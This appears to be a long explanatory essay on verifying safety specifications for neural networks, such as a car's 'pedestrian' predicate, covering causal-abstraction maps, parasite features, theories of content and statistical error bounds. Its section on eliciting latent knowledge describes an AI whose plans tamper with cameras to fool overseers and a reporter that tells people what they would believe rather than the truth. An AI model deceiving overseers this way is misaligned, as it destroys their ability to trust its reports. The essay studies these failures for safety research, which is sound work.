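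In one task, hierarchical equality, the network must decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Using rotations, Geiger, Wu and colleagues had located this algorithm with 100% accuracy in the first layer of a small network, 57% in the second and 50% in the third, which is chance. The network seemed to compute the two equalities early and then merge them. But when Sutter and colleagues used the flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached over 80% even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

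The maps failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it. Further tests by Sutter and colleagues suggest that their flexible maps were too small to find it.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. It then outputs the name that wasn't repeated. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learn this task, yet the flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

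Training affects how simple the map can be. The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. When the map was a reversible network with eight layers, it aligned the algorithm with the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers achieved perfect alignment only as training went on, and rotations came close only once the model was fully trained. This suggests that training gradually puts the variable into a form that a simple map can extract, and that the eight-layer map had been performing computation that the model had not yet learned.

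### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Ambiguity has other sources besides flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough to list its possible explanations. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute this from simpler steps. One might check for "at least one" and "both", while another checks for "only the first" and "only the second".

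They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute the right answer on their own. They found 85, and each had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations, or about 45,500 in total. They then started from two of the 56 algorithms they had listed and looked for sets of neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total. That count excludes trivial variants that only swap 0 and 1, and none of the mappings involved a rotation.

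When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the ambiguity, presumably because it had less spare capacity, but the improvement levelled off beyond four operations.

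Nobody can run such a count on a large model, but Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest defence is to forbid flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues' proof relies on maps that can send each mixture to any location, which a linear map can't do. The Pythia results also favour linear maps, since these came close to perfect accuracy only when the model had learned the task. But linear maps can still exploit chance structure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that rotations could raise the accuracy on a random network once its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its input. Some concepts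 also don't lie along straight lines. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

A more serious problem is that a linear map can connect two unrelated parts of a network, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) shows. The paper's thought experiment is about grammar, but it works just as well for a car.

Suppose a car ignores pedestrians. One neuron, g, is +1 when there is a pedestrian and −1 when there isn't, but it isn't connected to anything later in the network. Another neuron, s, is +1 for a red light and −1 for a green one, and the car stops when s is above 0. Now take the linear map

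u = g + s, v = g

and claim that u holds `pedestrian`. With a green light, u is 0 if there is a pedestrian and −2 if there isn't. Insert u = 0 into a scene with an empty road, where v = −1. To return to the original neurons, we calculate s = u − v = 0 + 1 = 1, and the car stops. Inserting u = −2 into a scene with a pedestrian gives s = −3, and the car drives on. Every swap that changes `pedestrian` has the effect that a safe algorithm would predict, in a car that would run the pedestrian over.

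Sutter, Yao and colleagues call u a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever some direction separates the inputs by the concept, another direction controls the output, and the activations within each group are close enough together. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

In this example, a swap between two scenes that both contain a pedestrian would reveal the fault, because the swap changes nothing and the car drives on as usual. That check doesn't help when the network already gives the right answers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying a one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so inserting the carry value from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone couldn't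 find such a variable, but the swaps worked when Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a general linear map on just two of the rotated dimensions.

They give two reasons to think that they had found a parasite. First, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the two-dimensional plane, but moving along the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer. The intervention therefore altered the output through a different change from the one a carry normally makes. By contrast, when they located a variable that Pythia-1b does use, which matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding outputs. Second, deleting the plane from Llama's activations reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They note that models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. Llama may also represent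 the carry in some non-linear way.

These checks are a real improvement on measuring accuracy alone, and an engineer could apply them to `pedestrian`. But they don't make the map unique, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that even a unique alignment could be a parasite.

Two other papers restrict the map in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignment maps aren't unique, and compares networks using linear maps in both directions that can't lengthen any vector. A limit like this would exclude the map from g and s to u and v, which stretches some vectors by a factor of about 1.6, but still allow rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where each variable is represented, and uses a stricter definition in which each variable has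 a separate block of the network. The 159 mappings for "exclusive or" already give each variable its own neurons, so requiring separate blocks isn't enough to determine which predicate a feature realises.

### How much accuracy is a simpler map worth?

Researchers could report how accurate the best map is at each level of complexity instead of banning flexible maps. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, simple maps would catch up with flexible ones in accuracy as the model learned the task, as one would hope. An engineer would then have a reason to prefer a rotation with 98% accuracy to an eight-layer network with 100%.

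But nobody has a principled way to trade the two off against each other. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about how complex a probe should be, and never resolved it. Their own results incline them towards linear representations, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. Sparsity doesn't decide between explanations either. Méloux and colleagues question whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron, and in their experiments even the simplest explanation wasn't unique.

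### New inputs

A lookup table for four scenes is useless for a fifth, so it seems reasonable to require a map to work on inputs it wasn't fitted to. Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this requirement. Their map had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their response to the theorem on this point. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, any algorithm that can be found in it using some alignment map, because such a map gives perfect control over the network's behaviour. But they argue that saying a network implements an algorithm explains little unless it helps to predict what the network will do next. For example, a child who has learned a general method for comparing pairs of shapes and faces should also be able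 to compare pairs of arrows. They also cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

They also suggest that the troublesome maps are hard to learn, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. Networks of this kind failed only for the algorithm that copies the first object. They learned nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms.

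Generalisation is probably the best of these defences, but its strength depends on how new the inputs are. The maps for untrained Pythia models worked on unseen sentences, as long as the names were familiar. For a car, someone has to decide whether the test scenes should include different streets, different weather or people away from crossings. Each new scene also needs a label, because without one nobody can calculate what the algorithm should do.

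### Does the mapping have to be unique?

One can also deny that having several explanations is a problem. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

For a safety specification, the answer depends on which predicates it contains. If it mentions only the camera image and the brakes, it doesn't matter how many algorithms fit the computation between them. Having several mappings is also harmless if they agree on which images contain a pedestrian and differ only in which neurons carry that information. It becomes a problem when the mappings disagree about the concepts themselves. In the "exclusive or" network, for example, a rule about the variable "both"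 has an obvious interpretation under one algorithm, but the other algorithm has no such variable.

Even when two mappings agree on every photograph, the choice between them can matter, because Con_spec proofs cover whole boxes of activation space, including corners that photographs may never reach. If the mappings disagree there, a proof about `pedestrian` could succeed with one and fail with the other.

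### Is this Newman's objection again?

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem with arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical objects trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. The theorem also closely resembles Newman's objection to Russell that any collection with enough members can have any given structure, although this comparison is an inference.

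Both proofs impose a structure by choosing a map that produces it, and both need enough things to map. On Ketland's analysis, a theory's Ramsey sentence requires only that the theory fit the observable facts and that there be the right number of objects. Similarly, if alignment maps are unrestricted, saying that a network implements an algorithm means little more than that it gives the right outputs and has enough internal states to map.

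The analogy isn't exact, because Newman needed only the number of objects, while the theorem also needs facts about how the network works, such as that no layer loses information about the input. Newman's argument leaves the predicate's extension open, whereas a causal test starts with an algorithm that already assigns a value of `pedestrian` to every image, and leaves open where the network holds that value. In the causal test, the extension becomes indeterminate only because rival algorithms that assign different values also pass.

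The most important difference is that activations have a structure that can justify restricting which maps are allowed. Newman found that excluding arbitrary relations achieved very little, because a bare collection has no structure that could favour one relation over another. In a network, the next layer multiplies activations by weights and adds the results. Unlike a lookup table, a linear map respects these operations, which gives researchers a reason to prefer linear maps that doesn't depend on taste. The Pythia experiments show that this preference makes a difference. But the parasite feature in the car that ignores pedestrians also respects these operations.

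## What else could make one mapping the correct one?

An intervention shows what a network does with a feature, but not why the network has that feature. Many philosophers think a state's history helps determine what it represents. If they are right, two mappings can pass the same causal tests even though only one matches what training selected the feature for.

### What is the feature for?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a network's activations could be about the world, rather than having only the meaning people read into them. They draw on theories in which an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood,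 which explains why there are still hearts. In a network, learning can take the place of natural selection.

If a neural state has a function, it can misrepresent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog in which flies usually trigger a certain neural state, but bees occasionally do too. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. But if evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, it represents flies and is wrong when a bee triggers it. Millière and Buckner point out that probes and interventions can't supply this standard of correctness, because determining what the state is supposed to carry information about requires a theory of content.

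This approach can identify the correct mapping when pedestrians and red lights are exchanged, which neither axioms nor Lewis's natural classes could do. Suppose a network has learned from stop-or-go labels alone, and its output named `red_light` responds to people. Training kept that output because its information about people in the road helped the car make the right decisions. So the output represents people, whatever its name, and a grounding map that reads `pedestrian` from the other output is wrong.

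The result isn't always useful. In another of the 27 mappings, the `red_light` output is true in every scene where the car must stop, and the `pedestrian` output is never true. Training kept the `red_light` output because it signalled a reason to stop, so its correct interpretation is "pedestrian or red light". No output represents pedestrians, so an engineer can't map `pedestrian` to any of them.

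A detector's function is also hard to identify when two properties always occur together. Suppose the upright moving shapes in the training scenes are exactly the people. Detecting either would have helped the car equally. One can reply that the people explain the labels, because the annotators would have marked "go" for a column of steam rising from a manhole. But the network received only pixels, so the shapes explain how its weights changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that existing theories differ in how much importance they give to informational and historical relations, so the choice between these explanations may depend on the theory. That choice determines whether a car that later brakes for steam has mistaken it for a pedestrian or correctly detected an upright moving shape.

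Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about the determinacy of content are misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the car usually stops, because we can explain this whether `pedestrian` means "person" or "upright moving shape". But a proof that the car satisfies "whenever `pedestrian`, `stop`" depends on which meaning is used. If the car stops for every upright moving shape but drives over a person lying in the road, the specification is true if `pedestrian` means "upright moving shape" and false if it means "person".

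The type of training matters too. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can acquire functions that involve the world when developers fine-tune them on human feedback, because the raters reward truthful answers and truth depends on the facts. They saw no such mechanism in CLIP, which learns only to match images with captions. If they are right, the caption directions that Con_spec uses carry information about wheels without having the function of detecting them. In a later blog post, they point to robot models that learn from images and actions together, so that training keeps the states that help the robot act successfully. By the same reasoning, a driving network trained in a simulator with a penalty for hitting people would more plausibly represent pedestrians than one trained only to copy labels.

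They also take seriously the possibility that networks have partly or fully "alien" contents, because training may select for features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match any human concept. The theory could then assign a definite content to every state in a driving network without assigning "pedestrian" to any of them.

### Where the word comes from

History may also determine what words refer to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still refers to Peano, and so says something false about him, because his use of the name traces back through other speakers to Peano. The view that reference depends on such links rather than on what the speaker knows is called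 externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words may refer in the same way, though they don't claim to have settled the matter.

Externalism explains how the engineers' word "pedestrian" refers to pedestrians, but a direction in activation space isn't a word that speakers have passed on. The nearest equivalent is a concept output trained on images labelled "pedestrian". Perhaps the output gets its reference from the label.

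Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, raises a problem with using a word's history to explain what it refers to. Philosophers often imagine a planet whose rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. The history of our word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since XYZ played no part in it. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was present whenever H₂O was. Similarly, the history of a `pedestrian` output can explain why it refers to pedestrians rather than lamp posts, but not why it refers to pedestrians rather than upright moving shapes.

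Ostertag considers whether deferring to experts would help, since chemists might use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O and never for pure samples of oxygen. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, and in the laboratory their standard of purity varies with the experiment. An account based on history alone can't determine which of these uses everyone else defers to. For a car, the equivalent of a pure sample is an image that separates the two candidates, such as an image of a person lying down or of steam with nobody near it. Expert labels on these images would help, but they would be new evidence, not part of the output's existing history.

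Ostertag also objects that, on Saul Kripke's original account, speakers must intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Millière and Buckner describe two replies, that a model's design can take the place of this intention and that mechanical repetition is enough without it. Neither reply explains why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen.

### Natural features and simple features

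We could apply Lewis's idea to features by choosing, among the directions that fit the labels, the one that marks the most natural class. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a similar hope for an AI whose goal is to make diamonds. If the AI describes the world in a rich enough causal language, the simplest description that predicts its observations might already contain a natural category for diamond. The programmers would only have to find it among the categories.

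But simplicity depends on the language. In the four driving scenes, let P mean that there is a pedestrian and R that the light is red. Let X be P ⊕ R, which is true when exactly one of P and R is true. We can take either the pair P and R or the pair X and R as the basic terms.

| Concept | True in scenes | With P and R as basic terms | With X and R as basic terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | c, d | P | X ⊕ R |
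| X | b, c | P ⊕ R | X |

In each language, the concept with a basic term is the simpler one. Using X as the extension of `pedestrian` also satisfies the driving rule, because "X or R" is true in scenes b, c and d. This mapping is one of the 27, and it is wrong about the person crossing at a red light in scene d.

A theorem limits how much the choice of programming language matters. The lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, because one can always add a translation program. The constant makes little difference to long descriptions, but for short concepts it can exceed the whole difference in length between the candidates' descriptions, as it does here.

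We could make P simpler by choosing a language in which "pedestrian" is a basic term, but its simplicity would then come from our choice rather than from anything in the network. The network's own units don't provide a neutral language either, since rescaling one activation can change which probe has the smallest weights without changing any output. And for a car that only has to stop or go, a single "reason to stop" category is simpler than separate categories for pedestrians and red lights.

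### Interpretation without natural properties

Interpretationists hold that the correct interpretation of a system is the one that makes the best sense of its behaviour as a whole, so they don't need a ranking of natural properties. Millière and Buckner describe a version by Lederman and Mahowald, who propose that language models have beliefs and intentions if attributing these to them gives the most tractable explanation of their behaviour.

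One common rule, the principle of charity, is to prefer interpretations that make most of the system's beliefs true. It rules out the mapping that swaps pedestrians and red lights. If a state is active when someone is in the road, it is true in every scene when read as "there is a pedestrian" but false in scene c when read as "there is a red light".

Charity is less helpful when the car makes mistakes. Suppose it brakes 100 times, 97 times for people and three times for steam. If the relevant state means "pedestrian", it is wrong three times. If it means "upright moving shape", it is right all 100 times, so charity supports the second meaning, and each further false alarm strengthens that support. An interpretationist can reply that the car's behaviour makes more sense as an attempt to avoid people, but then someone has to decide how much weight to give this purpose against the three errors.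 Charity has the wrong bias for a safety specification, because it favours meanings that count the network's errors as correct.

### Two reporters with the same labels

People can settle many of these cases by labelling the images, but only where they can judge what is going on. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, examines cases where they can't. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve a plan if the predicted video looks good.

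Some plans could swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look good, but the predictor could hardly predict it correctly without using the fact that the diamond was gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal computation. In a specification, such a reporter would be the grounding map for `diamond_in_room`.

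Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts and answers from those. The human simulator uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them. Here is the same contrast for a predictor in a car. In the third scene, a child behind a van casts a shadow too faint for any annotator to notice, but the predictor uses it.

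| Scene | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in plain view | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Open, empty road | no pedestrian | no pedestrian | no pedestrian |
| Child behind a van | no pedestrian | pedestrian | no pedestrian |

If the training data contain only scenes like the first two, the reporters give identical answers, so they have the same loss. If the third scene is included with its human label, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the annotator's mistake. Adding more labels of this kind therefore can't give the direct translator the lower loss.

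Better-informed labels help to a limited extent. Someone who planned the tampering can label it even if other people would miss it, and AI assistants could help people understand more. But a reporter that simulates the better-informed person also fits the new labels. Such a reporter fails only where the predictor uses facts that even this person doesn't understand.

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that would make training favor the direct translator over the human simulator. A penalty on complexity does this only if the translator is simpler. It might be, because it needs only the definitions of some concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world. But the translator can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends on the human model. If the simulator needs 10 million parameters, the penalty would favor a translator that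 needs 1 million. A translator for a larger and stranger predictor might need 100 million, and then the penalty would favor the simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question doesn't remove the problem, because even one concept can be arbitrarily hard to translate.

A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although the translator can reuse work the predictor has done. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising than those they had considered earlier, provided that the training questions are hard enough that reusing this work saves time.

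They also consider penalising reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes. The human simulator needs the finished video, while the translator could stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But suppose a robber first fixes the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. What people will believe about the diamond is then settled before what happens to it. A reporter that answers as soon as either is settled would finish before the translator, and would be wrong if the robber then stole the diamond.

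Another penalty targets reporters that work with many different predictors, as the human simulator does. A simulator could avoid this penalty by memorising one predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. This takes little memory if the memorised predictor is simple to describe.

These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Ying and colleagues overcame a similar failure in their truth probes by training on a wider range of labelled examples, which suggests the danger is real but not inevitable. But their fix relied on correct labels, which nobody can provide for a tampering method that no human understands.

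### When the network divides the world differently

A direct translator can exist only if the network's internal variables correspond in some way to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator can check each point for the diamond and convert the result into the person's terms. A driving network might similarly divide the road into small cells and record whether each is occupied and how fast its contents are moving. The predicate `pedestrian` would then correspond to a pattern across many cells rather than to a single feature.

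Arbital uses diamonds to show how an apparently exact definition can fail. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To give an AI a goal defined this way, the programmers need to know what carbon atoms really are and how the AI's model of the world represents them, and they may lack either kind of knowledge.

The page describes an AI that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The real universe is quantum-mechanical, so none of the AI's hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the AI's camera shows. The AI then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the simulation. Its definition of diamond is unchanged but no longer applies to anything the programmers had in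 mind.

A critical comment on the page argues that the example misrepresents the problem, because few people would hand-code a definition of diamond. If an AI learned from experience what a word refers to, the same learning process could adjust the word's meaning when the AI's model of physics changed. This is a fair point about cars, since engineers already train their grounding maps and can retrain them when the network changes. But retraining needs new labels, and the human simulator can fit those too.

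Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches that are harder to describe than the one between atoms and objects. A network's variables might be neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours, and might not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept. They still think a correct reporter should exist in such cases, but they have no general way to recognise it.

### Where does "pedestrian" end?

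Human concepts are often vague. People may disagree about whether someone on a kick scooter, or with one foot out of a parked car, is a pedestrian, and more information about the scene may not settle it. The difficulty may therefore go beyond getting the network to match the facts, since there may be no fact about whether some scenes contain a pedestrian.

Suppose 980 of 1,000 scenes are clear and 20 are borderline. If each borderline scene can reasonably go either way, `pedestrian` has 2²⁰ acceptable extensions, just over a million. So `pedestrian` isn't strictly determinate even for the people who wrote the specification, and we can't reasonably expect a network to settle what they left open. But all these extensions agree on the 980 clear scenes. Exchanging pedestrians and red lights changes how clear scenes are classified, so it is a mistake rather than another acceptable way to draw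 the boundary.

Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside and count a reporter as failing only if its answer is unambiguously wrong, for example if it says the diamond is in the room after a thief has taken it. This standard covers the child behind the van, who is clearly a pedestrian even though nobody can see them.

Others who responded to the report wondered whether any method could extend human concepts safely. Suppose a method never applied `pedestrian` wrongly and could always find at least one new scene where the word applied. Engineers could add that scene to the labels and repeat the process until they had classified everything. Some scenes would be so unfamiliar that people would first have to decide what they wanted the word to cover, and the original labels don't record those decisions. This argument casts doubt on whether such a method is possible, but the respondents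 had no formal proof that it is impossible.

The argument requires a true boundary to exist. One reply is that some scenes may have no true answer, so a reporter could classify them as ambiguous, and a planner could choose actions that lead only to clear scenes. A car can often do this by slowing down for anything that might be a pedestrian. Another reply is that two possible boundaries can agree on every labelled scene and differ on a new one. A method that must never apply `pedestrian` wrongly would have to withhold the label from the new scene, so it could not classify every scene.

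Arbital adds that redrawing a category in more detail can involve a decision about values. Once the diamond-making AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which is chemically like ordinary carbon but heavier, counts as carbon. The page compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person when we already know the facts about its brain and the open question is how much we should care about it. For a car, deciding whether people on kick scooters are pedestrians also means deciding whom the rule protects. The engineers can't discover that decision by examining the network, though they can write it into the specification.

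## What can be proved about a specification when several mappings remain?

An engineer who can't narrow the mappings down to one can check a specification against all of them. If the specification is true under every admissible mapping, the engineer doesn't need to know which one is intended, provided that the intended one is among them. Philosophers call this approach supervaluation. Bas van Fraassen introduced it in the 1960s for sentences with names that refer to nothing, and others later applied it to vague words.

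A sentence is determinately true if every admissible interpretation makes it true, and indeterminate if some make it true and others make it false. For example, 27 pairs of extensions fit the driving rule. In scene c, where someone is crossing on a green light, `pedestrian(c)` and `red_light(c)` are both indeterminate. But `pedestrian(c) ∨ red_light(c)` is determinately true, because every pair puts c in at least one of the two extensions. So we can't work out the verdict on a compound sentence from the verdicts on its parts. We have to evaluate the whole sentence under each interpretation and compare the results.

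### From 27 to 12 to 4

The specification "whenever `pedestrian`, `stop`" is true of the car under all 27 pairs. The intended pair is one of them, so the car stops for pedestrians in these four scenes, which can be shown without labeling any concepts.

An ambulance with the same network might be programmed to drive on in an emergency unless the `pedestrian` output is true. Whether it stops in b, c or d then depends on which of the 27 mappings the network learned. In each of the three, the network may output "pedestrian only", "red light only" or "both", and the ambulance stops unless the output is "red light only".

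| Requirement | Choices in b | Choices in c | Choices in d | Mappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the original driving rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Also never misses a pedestrian | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Also never reports one who isn't there | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With the other 15 mappings, the ambulance drives on while someone is in the road in c, d or both. Eight of the 12 safe mappings make it stop for the red light in b, which wastes time but hits nobody. Correct labels for `pedestrian` in c and d would leave only the 12 safe mappings, and adding a correct label in b would leave the four that also fit the roadside observer's log.

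The counts aren't probabilities, because training doesn't draw a mapping at random. Twelve out of 27 is 44%, but the ambulance could be much more or much less likely to be safe than that.

A tool that reads `pedestrian` from the network's own output would approve all 27 mappings, including the 15 dangerous ones.

### Checking many mappings at once

Listing the mappings is often unnecessary. If a predicate appears only in the "if" part of a rule, the rule holds under every mapping exactly when it holds for the union of the predicate's extensions. For example, 20 borderline scenes can be classified in about a million ways, but to satisfy "whenever `pedestrian`, `stop`" under all of them, the car only has to stop in the clear pedestrian scenes and in all 20 borderline ones. If a predicate appears only in the "then" part, the same is true with the intersection instead of the union.

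This shortcut can fail when two predicates vary together. The rule "whenever `stop` holds, `pedestrian` or `red_light` holds" is true under all 27 pairs. But no scene belongs to every version of `pedestrian`, and none belongs to every version of `red_light`, so replacing each predicate with the intersection of its versions would make the rule look false.

Linear probes allow a similar shortcut. Of the three probes that gave identical scores on typical images, A computed 3h₁ + h₂, B computed h₁ + 3h₂, and C was their average. An average can't be positive unless at least one of the two numbers is. So if the car stops whenever A or B is positive, it also stops whenever C or any other weighted average of A and B is positive. Two proofs, one for A and one for B, therefore cover infinitely many probes. However, the car must also stop for an empty crossing, because B falsely detects a pedestrian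 there.

The number of extra stops needed to stay safe under every mapping rises quickly as the set of probes grows. For any number t, the probe t·h₁ + (4 − t)·h₂ gives the same scores on the typical images. If h₁ and h₂ differ on an image, some value of t makes the score positive. Without a limit on t, the car would have to stop for all such images. The ambulance has the same problem. It could stop whenever either of its two outputs is true, which is safe under all 27 mappings, but then it would stop in b, c and d like an ordinary car.

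Reinforcement learning has a similar method, called safe policy improvement. It keeps a set of world models that fit the data so far, and accepts a change in an agent's behaviour only if the change is a certified improvement under all of them (Delgrange, 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*). It needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general environments.

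Agreement between mappings does not show that a specification holds as intended if the intended mapping is missing from the set. For example, a hundred mappings trained on human labels may all fail to detect a child behind a van. The specification can then be true under all of them while the car drives at the child.

### An error bound for one imperfect mapping

Instead of checking many mappings, an engineer can pick one and measure how often it is wrong. Let P and Q be the intended predicates and P′ and Q′ the network's versions. Suppose a verifier has proved P′ → Q′ for every input, and consider a scene in which P is true and Q is false. If P′ is false there, it has missed P. If P′ is true, the proof implies that Q′ is true as well, so Q′ has fired without Q. There is no other possibility, and therefore

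Pr(P and not Q) ≤ Pr(P and not P′) + Pr(Q′ and not Q)

The bound holds even if the two kinds of error are not independent, and however the network computes P′ and Q′. For the rule about stopping, Q is a fact about the brakes that a sensor can record, so the second term should be close to zero, but the first can be large. If the four driving scenes are equally common and the network has swapped pedestrians and red lights, P′ misses the pedestrian in scene c, and the first term is 25%. The ambulance hits someone in 25% of scenes, so the bound is exact here.

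If the proof covers only part of activation space, we have to add to the bound the probability that a scene falls outside that part. The bound then also applies to Con_spec proofs, which are otherwise sound only relative to the grounding map. It wouldn't be very useful for those proofs, because the truck boxes that passed every specification were so small that almost every truck falls outside them.

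### What 3,000 scenes can show

If an engineer checks 3,000 independent scenes and finds no misses, the miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of finding no misses in n such scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this falls to 5% when p is about 0.0998%. A single miss would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard two-sided version of this calculation. It gives 0.12% for the same 3,000 scenes because it splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit.

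Extra mappings loosen the bound only a little. To bound the miss rates of all 27 mappings at once, we can divide the allowed 5% chance of error by 27, which gives a mapping with no misses a bound of about 0.21%. An engineer who tries 27 probes on the same scenes and keeps the best one needs this correction too.

It is easy to read more into 0.1% than it supports:

- It is a share of all scenes, not of pedestrians. If 1% of scenes contain a pedestrian, 3,000 scenes contain only about 30 of them, and the bound allows the network to miss one pedestrian in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000 scenes that each contain a pedestrian.
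- The scenes have to be independent. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 consecutive frames are 100 seconds of one drive.
- Someone has to know where the pedestrians are. If the check relies on human labels, we have to add the probability that a pedestrian is present but unlabelled, and more labels from the same annotators won't reduce it.
- Small risks accumulate. With a 0.1% chance of a miss in each of 1,000 independent scenes, the chance of at least one miss is 63%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million scenes without a miss.

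### When the scenes change

If the proof of P′ → Q′ covers every input, it still holds when the weather changes. The measured error rates may not, because they apply only to the distribution the test scenes came from. Suppose the miss rate was at most 0.1% and 5% of the new scenes show snow, which the test never included. If the other 95% are like the old scenes, the miss rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%.

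Milder changes raise the miss rate less. If no kind of scene becomes more than twice as common, the miss rate can at most double. But this argument works only if the test distribution included every kind of scene the car will meet, which an engineer usually can't establish.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recommend assuming that the distribution will shift, because powerful AI creates new situations. One of their examples is that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

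They also warn that a substitute for a complex predicate can fail once a system optimises against it. A planner that searches for routes on which P′ is false will tend to find the detector's mistakes. Suppose it compares 10,000 routes and the detector misses a pedestrian on 0.1% of them. If those ten or so routes are the fastest, the planner will choose one of them.

### Guarantees for learned judgements

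*RepV* attaches a probability to each verdict on whether a robot's plan complies with a rule. One language model writes the plan as a short program. A second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, classifies the plan as compliant or non-compliant with a rule written in English and generates an explanation. A text encoder turns the plan and the explanation into 1,536 numbers, and a small trained network with 197,000 parameters reduces these to ten. A linear boundary then separates the verdicts that are probably right from those that are probably wrong, which the system reverses.

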